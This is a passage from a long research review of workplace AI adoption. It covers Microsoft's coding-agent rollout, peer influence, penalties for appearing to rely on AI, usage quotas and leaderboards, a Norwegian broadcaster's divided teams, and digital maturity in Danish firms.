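Another possible explanation is that engineers chose whether to try the tool, and did so for different reasons. An engineer who had ignored the editor's assistant for three months and then opened a command-line agent probably had a particular reason, such as a large, tedious job. Regular AI users may have opened it out of curiosity. The first group would then be more likely to keep using it, even if experience discouraged no one.

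In either case, experience probably still increased the number of regular users. If inexperienced people again have the invented 2% weekly chance of trying the tool, and half of those who try it keep using it, then over sixteen weeks 28% would try it and 14% of the group would keep using it. With the estimates for the most experienced group, 44% would try it and about 46% of those would keep using it, or 20% of the group.

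As in the 66-firm experiment, one tool's logs don't record the use of others. An engineer who divided the work between the agent and the editor's assistant might have used the agent on only four days out of fourteen. A firm that looked only at the agent's logs could conclude that its most committed AI users had lost interest.

### Coding activity and seniority

The results for pull requests give some support to the task exposure explanation. Engineers who wrote more code had more occasions to use a coding agent, and they were more likely to try it and to keep using it. The result for continued use may be partly mechanical, because someone who codes every day has more chances to reach five days of use than someone who codes once a week. But the differences are modest. If engineers who had created no pull requests had a 2% chance of trying the agent in a given week, the busiest group's chance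 would be 2.7%.

Trying Copilot CLI was only modestly related to seniority. Engineers in the two most junior grades had 13% and 14% lower odds of trying it than mid-level engineers, while those one grade above mid-level had about 22% higher odds. Managers didn't differ detectably from mid-level engineers, although the estimates for managers are imprecise. People in their first year at Microsoft had 11% higher odds of trying it than those who had been there for five to fifteen years, but length of service otherwise made no clear difference.

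The result for junior engineers is the reverse of the Danish pattern, in which workers with less experience in their occupation were more likely to use ChatGPT. Juniors may find it harder to check an agent's work, judging by comments in a survey of 609 people who had attended an internal event on coding agents. One developer thought the tools suited senior people, who can break a job into small pieces and check the results, and doubted that juniors could use them as effectively. The respondents are probably more enthusiastic than the average engineer, but the explanation is plausible because an agent can produce a lot of code that a beginner can't judge.

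The output data give no reason to think that juniors used agents less because they would gain less from them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared weeks in which the same engineer used Copilot CLI or Claude Code with weeks in which they used neither. Mid-level engineers merged about 21% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and engineers below that level had larger gains. However, the juniors who chose to use an agent may have been unusually capable, and engineers may use agents more in weeks when their work suits the tools.

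### Influence, instructions and similarity

Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that adoption is "substantially social", because coworkers' use predicted first use better than anything else they measured. This could happen in several ways. Henley (2026), in *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI*, cites a 2011 study in which developers considered watching their peers one of the best ways to discover new tools. Colleagues can also save a person the trouble of experimenting. In *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health*, a study of software that writes clinical notes, a third of the 39 surveyed staff who hadn't adopted it were waiting for feedback from others. Colleagues who had adopted it offered help and shared templates.

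Colleagues can also make people anxious. In LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026), the psychologist Cat Hicks says a team that feels safe to experiment and a team afraid of looking foolish have the same usage figures in the short term.

But coworkers' use could predict an engineer's use even if nobody influenced anybody. For example, one group in a division might build new apps, which suits the agent, while another maintains an old system. Suppose each engineer who hasn't tried the agent has a 6% chance of trying it in any week in the first group and a 2% chance in the second. After four weeks, 22% of the first group and 8% of the second have tried it. In the fifth week, the remaining engineers in the first group are still three times as likely to start because of their work, and more of their coworkers already use the agent.

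Researchers call this clustering of similar people homophily. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate it from influence. Their controls would remove only part of the difference in the example, because both groups belong to the same division and may create the same number of pull requests.

The Microsoft study's design rules out one way of getting cause and effect backwards, in which engineers first adopt AI and then seek out colleagues who use it. One reason to worry about this is that *When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 152 software professionals, found that AI use went with more consultation of colleagues. At Microsoft, the researchers identified each engineer's regular reviewers from the months before January and counted a reviewer's use only if it came before the engineer's own.

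Instructions from managers are another possible cause. *‘No Longer Optional’*, by the journalist Erin Davis (June 2025), describes a Business Insider report about an email in which the head of Microsoft's developer division told managers to consider employees' use of AI tools in performance reviews. If one senior manager passed on such a message in January and another waited until March, use would rise in one group two months before the other. The division term wouldn't remove this difference, because each division contains many such groups.

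LeadDev reports that the biggest predictor "wasn't a mandate from the top, a training course, or a polished internal demo". Murphy-Hill and colleagues didn't include any of these as predictors, so they can't show that coworkers mattered more. They also say the association with managers' use may reflect implicit or explicit directives.

A case from China shows how strongly a company's instructions can affect AI use across whole units. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that opened its own AI assistant to about 5,000 employees in March 2025. Only 14.8% used it in the first month. The company then required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month and threatened to fine those who repeatedly fell short. In April, 31.2% of the employees used the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1% did in May.

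In July, headquarters lowered the target to 100 but told the branches only by memo. Nineteen branches switched at once, while fifteen were still enforcing the old target in December. Employees' monthly totals clustered near 200 until their branch switched, and then near 100. Someone who saw only these totals would find that employees used AI about as much as their branch colleagues, and might conclude that they were copying one another.

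Much of this use was also fake. Under the first target, 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. Gong and colleagues estimate that the lower target cut the average employee's use by 29 queries a month, about 90% of them repeats or unrelated to work. First use is even easier to fake than a monthly total, because an employee only has to open the tool once. That may be why a manager's use at Microsoft was associated with an 82% increase in the odds of trying Copilot CLI but only a 22% increase in the odds of continuing to use it.

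The strongest predictor was use among everyone under the same manager's manager, some of whom an engineer may hardly know. If engineers mainly learned by watching one another, one might expect use among their regular code reviewers, whose work they see closely, to matter most. People under the same senior manager probably also have related projects and attend the same training events, so the result fits shared instructions and similar circumstances at least as well as it fits learning from one another. LeadDev offers another interpretation, that engineers treat use across the wider group as a signal of what the organisation values.

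The comparison may understate the reviewers' influence, though. An engineer with four regular reviewers reaches 25% when one of them tries the tool, whereas a group of forty reaches it only when ten people do. The larger group also includes the engineer's own teammates, and any reviewer who belongs to it counts in both measures, so part of the reviewers' influence may be included in the group's figure.

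The Microsoft results support the claim that coworkers matter less for staying with the agent than for trying it. This is weaker than the claim by software engineering researcher Daniel Russo, quoted in LeadDev, that "Trying is social; staying is about fit." Heavy use in the wider group was still associated with 66% higher odds of staying, about twice the increase for the busiest coders. The same hidden causes could explain why coworkers' use is associated with both trying and staying, because an agent that suits a group's code will attract and keep more of its engineers.

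### What experiments add

To separate peers' influence from their similarity, researchers need a person's peers, or what those peers do, to be determined almost at random. Barwick, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese university that assigned roommates at random, so students did not end up together because they had similar habits. An increase of one standard deviation in roommates' use of phone apps raised a student's own use by 5.8%, a modest effect. This result may not carry over to coding agents at work, where colleagues may have more reason than roommates to copy one another.

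Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) found a larger response in an experiment on AI itself, reported in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*. They asked parents how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager. Each parent gave an amount for several scenarios, in which the share of other teenagers in their state using AI ranged from 20% to 80%. Parents could actually receive the subscription or the money, so their answers had consequences. The average amount rose by $1.83 for every extra 10 percentage points, and was more than 60% higher in the highest scenario than in the lowest.

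The parents didn't think AI was better when more teenagers used it, so Bursztyn and colleagues attribute the effect to a fear of falling behind rather than to learning from others. Engineers whose managers compare them in performance reviews might feel a similar fear. But the parents were buying for their children, and answering several scenarios in a row may have drawn their attention to what other families were doing. An engineer who sees a colleague's agent fix a difficult bug also learns something about what the agent can do, which the parents couldn't learn from a usage percentage alone.

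Workplace experiments on coworkers' influence are scarcer. Licences for close coworkers made little difference in the 66-firm Copilot experiment, but people with licences don't necessarily use them. Castro et al. have registered a trial at a commercial bank that tests help from a colleague more directly. Its first phase covers twenty pairs of similar branches. In each pair, one randomly chosen branch has at least one employee who encourages colleagues to use the bank's AI tool and solves their problems with it. The intervention began in September 2026 and runs until the end of 2027. The trial won't show what happens when people merely see their colleagues using AI, since the helpers' job is to assist them.

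Influence doesn't have to be strong to matter for differences between teams. Henley describes a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in which each person adopts something once enough others have. If r(t) is the share of people who have adopted by round t, and F(x) is the share whose personal threshold is at most x, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Suppose a team of ten engineers has thresholds of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The first engineer tries the agent without any encouragement. That brings use to 10% of the team, which is enough for the second engineer to try it. Their use is enough for the third, and eventually all ten use it. If the second engineer in an otherwise identical team has a threshold of 20%, the first still starts, but nobody else has a threshold of 10% or less, so use stops at one person in ten.

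The average threshold is 45% in the first team and 46% in the second, a difference that no attitude survey of ten people could detect. A manager comparing the two teams may find no difference in skills, workload or attitudes large enough to explain the gap in use. Real teams are less sensitive to such small differences, because people also hear about tools from other teams, newsletters and managers. Coworkers can discourage use as well as encourage it. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, one doctor described a "herd effect" in which seeing many colleagues ignore the tool might lead the doctor to ignore it too.

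## A technology company's coding assistant: when using AI looks like incompetence

Someone who thinks an AI tool is useful may still avoid it because of what colleagues would think. Gai, Hou and Tu tested this explanation at a large Chinese technology company in their 2025 working paper, *Competence Penalty Is a Barrier to the Adoption of New Technology*. They combined a year of usage logs with an experiment and a survey of engineers.

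### Few engineers tried the assistant

The company had built a coding assistant similar to GitHub Copilot and installed it on every work device. Engineers could switch it on with one click, and in internal tests it had raised productivity by up to 30%. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports that only 41% of the 28,698 software engineers in the logs used the assistant even once from January to December 2024, although the company promoted it. By comparison, over 90% of the people who won a licence in the 66-firm Copilot experiment tried the tool.

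The gap between men and women grew during the year. In the first month, 9% of men and 5% of women had tried the assistant, and after twelve months 43% of men and 31% of women had. (Danish women were also less likely than men in the same occupation to use ChatGPT.) Age made less difference than gender to who tried the assistant, with engineers aged 32 or over only 3 to 5 percentage points behind younger ones. But age made more difference to how much they used it. Among engineers who had tried the assistant, the median number of prompts was 240 for older engineers and 424 for younger ones, compared with 222 for women and 327 for men.

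The gender gap explains little of the low overall rate, though. Most of the engineers were men, so if women had tried the assistant at the same rate as men, the overall rate would have risen only from 41% to 43%.

The researchers say access, skills, policy and job function can't explain the gaps between groups, according to HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*. The logs can't fully establish this, because two engineers with the same job function may write very different code. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), however, found no significant gender gap when it estimated how much of programmers' code AI had written.

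### Lower ratings for the same code

To find out how engineers judge colleagues who use AI, Gai, Hou and Tu asked 1,026 engineers, half of them women, to review the same piece of Python code. They varied whether they described the code's author as a man or a woman, and whether they said the author had used AI. The engineers then rated the author's competence on an 11-point scale.

Authors who had supposedly used AI received an average rating of 6.18, 9% lower than the 6.80 for the others. The table combines figures from Çıtak with those from *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), which reports a later experiment at Microsoft.

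| Who rated whom | Change in competence rating with AI | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, rating any author | −0.62 | −0.31 |
| Everyone, rating a man | −0.41 | −0.21 |
| Everyone, rating a woman | −0.83 | −0.42 |
| Engineers who used the assistant | Not significant | −0.02 |
| Engineers who didn't use it | −0.90 | −0.46 |
| Men who didn't use it, rating a woman | −1.79 | −0.89 |

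Ratings of the code itself hardly changed, but the engineers gave its author less credit. This is partly reasonable, because a program written mostly by AI reveals less about the person who submitted it. But that doesn't justify giving women less credit than men for the same code. When the author had supposedly used AI, the engineers attributed 40% of the work to a male author and 35% to a female one.

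It is less certain that AI use costs women more than men. The figures imply that ratings had a standard deviation of about 2, and each of the four versions had about 256 raters. The drop for either sex therefore has a standard error of roughly

2 × √(2/256) ≈ 0.18

and the difference between the two drops has one of about 0.25. The extra 0.42 points that women lost is only 1.7 times that, so it could be due to chance. The drop for men is more than twice its own standard error, which conflicts with Gai's comment to HR Reporter that a man's competence rating stays the same when he uses AI.

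Only engineers who didn't use the assistant rated its users as less competent. Whether this penalty would disappear once everyone had tried the tool depends on why these engineers hadn't tried it. If they avoided it because they already thought of AI as a crutch for weak programmers, they might still think so after being required to use it.

### How much the expected penalty explains

An unfair rating affects adoption only if people expect it. Gai, Hou and Tu asked 919 engineers how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that their manager would think less of their coding ability after learning that they used AI. Of those who expected almost no penalty, 61% had used the assistant, compared with 33% of those who answered above 4. Hujber quotes the researchers' conclusion in *Employee use and perceived impacts on their competence* that the expected penalty explained gaps in adoption better than other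 factors, such as the perceived effort of learning the tool.

Expected penalties still explain little of the gap between men's and women's adoption. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of having used the assistant by about 0.76. Women's average answer was 1.96 and men's was 1.75, and that difference of 0.21 points multiplies the odds by 0.76^0.21, or about 0.94. If women otherwise adopted the assistant at the men's rate of 43%, this would lower their rate to about 41.5%. Their actual rate was 31%, so women's greater fear of their manager's judgement accounts for only one or two of the twelve percentage points.

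The averages are also very low on a scale that goes up to 7. Even if the whole association were causal and every engineer stopped expecting any penalty, the share who had tried the assistant would rise only from 41% to about 46%.

These calculations may understate the effect of image concerns. The survey question covered only managers, while the experiment measured the opinions of fellow engineers, and some people may have been reluctant to admit their fears in a survey about their own workplace. The calculations could also overstate the effect, because someone who looks down on AI users may both avoid the tool and assume their manager feels the same way.

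Gai told HR Reporter that the women thought the tool made them more productive but still did not use it. The technology acceptance model can't easily explain that, but Makridis's model can, because in it low psychological safety (θ) discourages use even when the benefit is clear.

### Giving up good advice when someone is watching

The penalty extends beyond one company and beyond programming. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 people and found that people who use AI at work both expect and receive negative evaluations. According to PsyPost, Reif began studying this after talking to employees who had no complaint about generative AI's output but hesitated to use it because of the social dynamics around it.

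*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), a poster presenting an earlier version of the work, found that people rated employees who got help from AI as less competent, less diligent and lazier than those who got help from elsewhere. This suggests that the penalty isn't only for accepting help. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate, which resembles the split between users and non-users at the Chinese company.

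None of this shows that workers change their behavior. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) tested whether they do, with 450 American freelancers hired through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. The freelancers sorted 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "truck". After choosing a category, they saw an AI's recommendation and, if it differed from their choice, could keep their answer or switch. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, that a human resources specialist would score them, and that 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay.

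Almog told a randomly chosen control group that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and told other workers that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate the workers would be at the same task with the same AI.

Workers whose switching was visible switched on 26.2% of the images, compared with 30.5% for the control group. They were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Over 50 images, that is about two fewer switches and one or two fewer correct answers. They spent about two seconds longer on each initial choice, but those choices were no more accurate.

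Almog explains the behaviour with a simple rule. Let p be how likely workers think it is that their own answer is right, and κ (kappa) the chance that the AI's answer is right. If only accuracy counts, they should switch whenever p is no higher than κ. If the evaluator also dislikes switching, the rule becomes

switch if p ≤ κ − λ

where λ (lambda) is the penalty that the worker expects for each switch, measured in correct answers.

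In a later part of the experiment, Almog rehired some of the workers and asked them to rate one another. They could earn more by favouring accurate colleagues but not independent ones, yet they marked a person down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer. This suggests that λ might be about one third. If κ is 0.85, a worker who expects to be rated this way should switch only when less than about 52% sure of their own answer, so someone who is 60% sure would turn down advice that is 85% likely to be right.

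Workers seemed to worry most about looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose whether their public feedback on Upwork would emphasise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. The share choosing confidence more than doubled when workers believed the feedback would also reveal whether they relied on AI more than average. But Almog had reminded these workers that heavy reliance might concern future employers, which may have influenced their choice. Telling workers that the specialist had been told about their good track record didn't make them any more willing to switch.

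The experiment gives the clearest evidence that image concerns reduce AI use, because it randomised whose use was visible. Almog thinks the effect would be larger in ordinary jobs, where evaluation criteria are vaguer. It could also be smaller, because long-time colleagues have much better evidence of someone's judgement than how often that person uses AI.

### Hidden use

Unlike the freelancers, office workers can often hide their use of AI. Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a podcast with Reif and her co-authors, says that the penalty can lead employees to do so. Butler and colleagues describe thirteen experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, even if only for proofreading.

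The Chinese company's logs record use of its assistant even by engineers who would deny it in a survey, but they don't record secret use of a chatbot on a private phone. Some of the 59% of engineers who never opened the assistant may therefore have used another AI. If women did this more often than men, the logs would exaggerate the gender gap.

Gai opposes making people disclose their use of AI, because those who fear being judged may stop using it or lie about how much they use it. But a reviewer who isn't told which parts of a program an AI wrote may check the wrong parts carefully.

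### When nearly everyone uses AI

If the penalty comes from people who don't use AI, it should be small where almost everyone uses it. Butler and colleagues tested this in October and November 2025 with 447 Microsoft engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, each with a note on whether its author had used AI and a label giving the author's rank as either the most junior grade or principal engineer.

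The AI note lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06. Butler and colleagues calculate that a penalty as large as the one in China would have been about 0.28 standard deviations. The engineers didn't rate AI users as lazier either.

Some engineers may have missed the note, which was a single sentence with no highlighting. In written feedback, engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 comments on code with the AI note and in 7 of 236 on code without it, so at least some had noticed. If fewer than about half noticed it, the results could still be consistent with a penalty as large as the Chinese one (0.13/0.28 ≈ 0.46).

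Evaluators rated the author of the same code 0.18 standard deviations more competent if the author was labelled "Principal". But AI use didn't lower junior authors' ratings more than senior authors' ratings, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that Microsoft's junior engineers were slower to try Copilot CLI because using AI would damage their reputation more.

There may be reasons other than familiarity with AI for the missing penalty. Engineers who know that their employer sells AI, and that managers may consider their use of it in performance reviews, might think differently of colleagues who use it, or might be careful about what they write in a company study. *Inspired or entitled?* suggests a simpler reason, that as AI tools become standard, a reviewer learns less about an engineer from knowing that they used them.

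### Rankings, quotas and use for show

Some employers have tried to make AI use a sign of competence. Meta's head of human resources told staff in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation the following year. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked the 250 employees who used the most tokens and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". An employee built it without being asked and took it down two days after the press reported on it. Meta also had an official dashboard of token use, aimed at software engineers.

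According to the leaderboard, Meta's roughly 85,000 employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The top user averaged 281 billion, about 400 times as many, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some employees had left AI agents running for hours to increase their totals.

Pressure of this kind can make employees afraid of not using AI, rather than of using it. Amazon told employees that their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but according to Fortune, several worried that managers were watching the counts anyway. 404 Media reports that an Amazon employee cheated on a leaderboard there after management said they weren't using AI enough. Engineers who hide their AI use at one company and those who fake it at another may both be worried about how they will be judged.

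Almog's rule also covers evaluators who reward reliance on AI, which makes λ negative. With κ at 0.85 and λ at −0.1, a worker switches to the AI's answer whenever they are no more than 95% sure of their own. Someone who is 90% sure therefore switches to an answer that is 85% likely to be right. Any reward or penalty for AI use itself pulls people away from the choice that would make their work most accurate.

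Pressure to use AI may not remove the older penalty for using it. The Chinese technology company had a team promoting its assistant, and non-users there still rated users lower. In Almog's experiment, the employer gave every worker the AI and judged them only on accuracy, yet the workers who rated one another still disliked heavy reliance on it. When everyone has to use AI, it is pointless to look down on someone merely for using it, but people can still disapprove of colleagues who use it too much.

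Quotas and leaderboards both distort usage figures. A leaderboard inflates the highest figures, so a few people appear to use AI hundreds of times as much as their colleagues. A quota makes people's usage look more alike, because many of them stop at or just above the required number. At the medical-device company that required 200 queries a month, Gong and colleagues found that 12% of active users sent exactly 200 and 95% sent no more than 220. Queries surged towards the end of each month.

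The quota got many people to try the assistant. But the fine for repeatedly missing it, about 2% of monthly pay, seems to have led even some people who had already used the assistant voluntarily to pad their totals with repeated or irrelevant queries. They sent fewer of these once the target fell to 100.

Employers have begun to change their approach. Amazon closed its leaderboard, saying the leaderboard had achieved its purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports new guidelines under which usage is not the goal. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) links a wider change in incentives to rising costs.

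A drop in use after such a change doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost interest in AI. When branches of the medical-device company halved their target, most of the queries that disappeared were padding. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the 500 or so sales staff whose results Gong and colleagues could observe, perhaps because people spent less time inventing questions for the assistant.

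## TV 2 in Norway: digital maturity across units and a team divided over AI

TV 2, a Norwegian broadcaster with about 1,000 employees, let staff choose their own AI tools without setting quotas or forcing anyone to use them. For *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation*, Moe, Berntzen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 employees between January and March 2026 and analysed the company's October 2025 survey of AI use, which 260 people answered.

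A broadcaster employs software developers, journalists, studio technicians and accountants, so its units probably differ in digital maturity. If maturity explains AI use, the software developers should use AI the most.

### Eight units, some of them very small

The table gives each unit's survey results. The number of daily users and the effect of one person are calculated from the published percentages.

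| Unit | Respondents | Use AI at all | Use AI daily | Daily users | Effect of one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial A | 36 | 91.7% | 55.6% | 20 | 2.8 points |
| Product and technology | 98 | 90.8% | 46.9% | 46 | 1.0 |
| Organisation, communication and legal | 12 | 91.7% | 33.3% | 4 | 8.3 |
| Production | 48 | 68.8% | 29.2% | 14 | 2.1 |
| Finance | 14 | 78.6% | 28.6% | 4 | 7.1 |
| Content strategy and publishing | 17 | 82.4% | 23.5% | 4 | 5.9 |
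| Editorial B | 17 | 58.8% | 17.6% | 3 | 5.9 |
| Marketing | 18 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 3 | 5.6 |

Editorial A's share of daily users was about nine points higher than product and technology's. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the editorial staff clearly weren't far behind the software developers. Marketing had the smallest share, although marketing professionals were the most likely of the 11 Danish occupations to have used ChatGPT for work.

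A few people can change the figures for small units a lot. In editorial B, 17.6% is three people out of 17, and two more daily users would have raised it to 29.4%, about the same as production. If the 17 were a random sample of a large unit, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 41%.

Some gap between the two editorial units is probably real, though. If people in both were equally likely to use AI daily, a gap at least this large would occur less than 2% of the time. But eight units make 28 possible pairs, so a large gap between at least one pair is more likely to appear by chance. Among people who used AI, 21 of 33 in editorial A rated its value as high or very high, compared with two of ten in editorial B.

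Moe and colleagues report that the gap was attributed to the type of content each unit makes and to differences in work culture. The first reason is task exposure, since a unit that writes many short news items may have more uses for a chatbot than one that films documentaries. The second could involve attitudes or procedural inertia, and the survey can't separate them.

Differences between units also accounted for a small part of the unevenness in AI use. If daily use counts as 1 and anything less as 0, a person's unit explains about 7% of the variation (R²), and sorting people into eight groups at random would explain nearly 3%. Within product and technology, 46 respondents used AI every day and 52 didn't.

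The company-wide figure of 37.7% daily use may be too high, because product and technology staff were probably more likely to respond than other employees. They made up 38% of respondents, but TV 2's 15 or so product development teams have only five to ten members each. The unit may also include staff outside those teams. Among the 162 respondents outside the unit, 32% used AI daily.

### A team that stopped experimenting

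One software team at TV 2 wanted to explore AI but ended up doing less with it. Most of the team were backend developers, who write the parts of a program that users don't see. The team had drawn up its own guidelines for responsible AI use, but its members still disagreed about which uses were acceptable. One developer became enthusiastic and used AI throughout the work, while another remained highly sceptical and preferred traditional methods.

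The disagreement grew worse after people linked a fault in live software to AI-generated code. The sceptic began to check the enthusiast's work more closely, and other developers became reluctant to review code they suspected AI had written. The enthusiast, who had been encouraging the others to experiment, withdrew from discussions about AI and stopped starting new projects. The team still agreed that AI would become more important and had identified several small trials worth running, but it ran none of them.

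Low digital maturity is an unlikely explanation, because these people wrote software for a living. They also knew about AI. Attitudes mattered a great deal, and they did so much damage partly because of how software teams work. When colleagues avoided reviewing a developer's AI-written code, that developer couldn't finish the work, however good the tool was. In Makridis's model, slow reviews reduce the benefit of using AI (*B*), and fear of blame for the next fault lowers psychological safety (*θ*).

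The sceptic may have been right to check more carefully after a fault. But developers make mistakes without AI too, and one fault doesn't show that the AI-written code was less reliable than the rest.

People at TV 2 chose this team as an especially informative example of barriers, so it isn't typical. The account also seems to rely on a single interviewee and mostly covers what the team did together. The enthusiast may have kept using AI alone. If so, usage logs would show one heavy user among several light ones, but the quarrel wouldn't appear in them.

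### Barriers within teams and across the company

People elsewhere at TV 2 also had very different beliefs about AI. One interviewee described saving seven hours by giving a task to a chatbot, while another had agreed with a colleague that they would both soon lose their jobs. Moe and colleagues conclude that informal opinion leaders often influenced AI use more than official guidance did.

Few teams had agreed on when and how to use AI. One interviewee described the company's culture as "anything goes", which made it easy to experiment, but people rarely compared the tools and prompts they had worked out for themselves. An HR leader admitted that the team member who led work on AI agents was "a bit alone in this". Another interviewee said older employees were often slow to try new tools without help.

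Many people also lacked time to experiment, because their ordinary work came first. One had taken a course and been impressed by Perplexity, an AI search tool, but hardly used it for months afterwards. This workflow constraint could explain differences between colleagues if some had more time than others, but Moe and colleagues didn't measure that.

Editorial staff also worried about credibility. One pointed out that an article written by a robot would still carry "my name, my signature, and my identity". The worry is partly an attitude, but it is also sensible, since the journalist has to answer for any factual error.

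TV 2 had general company-wide guidelines, but people interpreted them differently. One presentation in a pitch for a popular programme included a picture of a house at the edge of a forest. Staff couldn't find the location, because AI had generated the picture. The manager who described this thought such images could make people feel deceived, but whoever included the picture may have considered it a harmless illustration.

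Units also had few ways to learn from one another. One interviewee wanted "worst-case examples" more than examples of best practice. A leader in a creative department wanted AI champions outside the technology department, who could show people unfamiliar with coding what was possible. The company is split between Bergen and Oslo, and some colleagues knew each other mainly through short video meetings and messages. Editorial staff worried about trust, developers about productivity, and operations staff about keeping systems stable. A long reorganisation into more independent teams also took attention away from AI.

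Weak sharing can explain why the gap in AI use between units lasts, but not how it began, since weak sharing affected all of them. If editorial A finds a good way to check transcripts and nobody tells editorial B, editorial B has to discover it alone. The freedom to experiment then helps the keenest people most.

### Digital records in Danish firms

Moe and colleagues list "uneven AI maturity" among the barriers to AI use, but they measure maturity by how many people in a unit use AI, how many use it daily and how many users find it valuable. A unit with little AI use is therefore immature by definition, so its immaturity can't explain its low use. To test whether immaturity limits AI use, researchers need a measure of digital maturity that doesn't include AI.

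In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) used such an index in surveys of Danish private-sector firms with at least five employees. About 2,300 firms answered in 2023 and 1,900 in 2024. Each reported how much of its information it kept in digital form in six areas: human resources, finance, marketing, customer feedback, supply chain and production. Each area was scored from 0 (none) to 3 (all), so the index runs from 0 to 18. Firms also rated how important cloud services were to their computer systems.

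Firms typically differed by nearly 5 points on this index (one standard deviation), which is close to the difference between keeping two of the six areas on paper and keeping them fully digital. Pulito and colleagues found that, among firms of similar size, industry, region and workforce, those scoring one standard deviation higher were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to have adopted "core AI", meaning machine learning, language processing, machine vision or voice recognition. About 31% of all firms had adopted it.

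Digital records are substantially associated with AI adoption but clearly don't fully explain it. Adopters of core AI averaged 13.7 on the index and non-adopters 10.8, but scores within each group typically varied by 4 or 5 points, so many firms with good digital records had not adopted AI and many with poor records had. In trade and transport, the index didn't significantly predict adoption.

About half of the firms used generative AI in 2024, and the index predicted its use about as strongly as it predicted the use of core AI. This is a little surprising, because a chatbot needs much less preparation than machine learning, which needs stored data and so is hard to use for firms that keep records on paper. Perhaps firms with digital records also have more staff who work at computers, or managers who like new technology. The index may then reflect something else that leads firms to adopt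 AI.

Pulito and colleagues took most firm characteristics from official records for 2022, but they measured digital maturity at the same time as AI adoption, in the same survey, and they advise particular caution about digital maturity for this reason. One person at each firm answered both sets of questions. At about 23% of firms, that person didn't know whether the firm used core AI, and the researchers counted these firms as non-adopters. If the people who knew least about their firm's technology also gave low scores for digital records, this would exaggerate the association between digital maturity and AI adoption.

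A further difficulty is that many cloud services now include AI features. Suppose that 30 of 100 firms buy an office package with cloud storage and an AI assistant, and that all 30 call cloud services important and report using AI. Of the other 70 firms, 40 consider cloud services important and 30 don't, and 10% of each group use AI for unrelated reasons. AI use is then 34 out of 70, or 49%, among firms that value cloud services, and 3 out of 30, or 10%, among the rest. The 39-point gap comes entirely from the package, not from valuing cloud services.

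Pulito and colleagues also examined what predicts breadth, measured as the number of different technologies a firm had adopted. A digital index one standard deviation higher was associated with about 0.2 to 0.3 more technologies among firms with core AI, and nearly 0.5 more among firms that used other advanced technologies, such as robots. Cloud services predicted adoption of AI but not breadth. The share of staff with university degrees in science and technology was also a better predictor of core AI adoption than of breadth.

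Breadth in this sense is the number of kinds of technology a firm has, not how widely its employees use them (intrafirm diffusion). A firm with a chatbot, a warehouse robot and a self-service checkout therefore has greater breadth than a firm with only a chatbot, even if one employee uses the chatbot in the first firm and everyone uses it all day in the second. The surveys support digital maturity as a predictor of which firms buy AI and how many kinds of technology they buy, but they don't test whether it explains who uses AI inside the firm.

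### From remote work to generative AI

*Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) avoids the timing problem by using a measure from before generative AI became widespread, namely remote work during the pandemic. The idea is that each technology a firm adopts leaves it with equipment, skills and ways of working that make the next one easier to adopt. For example, a firm whose staff worked from home had to give them secure access to its files, and an AI system may later need the same access.

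Schubert studied American job adverts, measuring a firm's earlier remote work by the share of its adverts that offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and the first nine months of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The outcome was the share of the firm's adverts that mentioned generative AI in the year to September 2024.

A simple comparison could mislead, because firms that like new technology may adopt both. Schubert therefore looked for firms that had offered remote work partly because of competition for staff. If many jobs in a city can be done from home, employers there are under pressure to offer it, but only a firm whose own jobs suit remote work can respond. For firm *f*, the measure of this pressure is

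Z_f = (φ₁T₁ + φ₂T₂ + … + φ_M T_M) × T_f

φ₁ is the share of the firm's 2019 adverts in city 1, T₁ is how suitable that city's jobs are for remote work, and T_f is how suitable the firm's own jobs are. Take two firms with T_f = 0.8, one hiring only in a city with a score of 0.6 and the other only in a city with 0.4. Their values of Z are 0.48 and 0.32. For two firms in the same cities with T_f = 0.1, the values are 0.06 and 0.04, so the city makes little difference to them. Schubert controlled for the city and firm scores separately and used only the effect of multiplying them.

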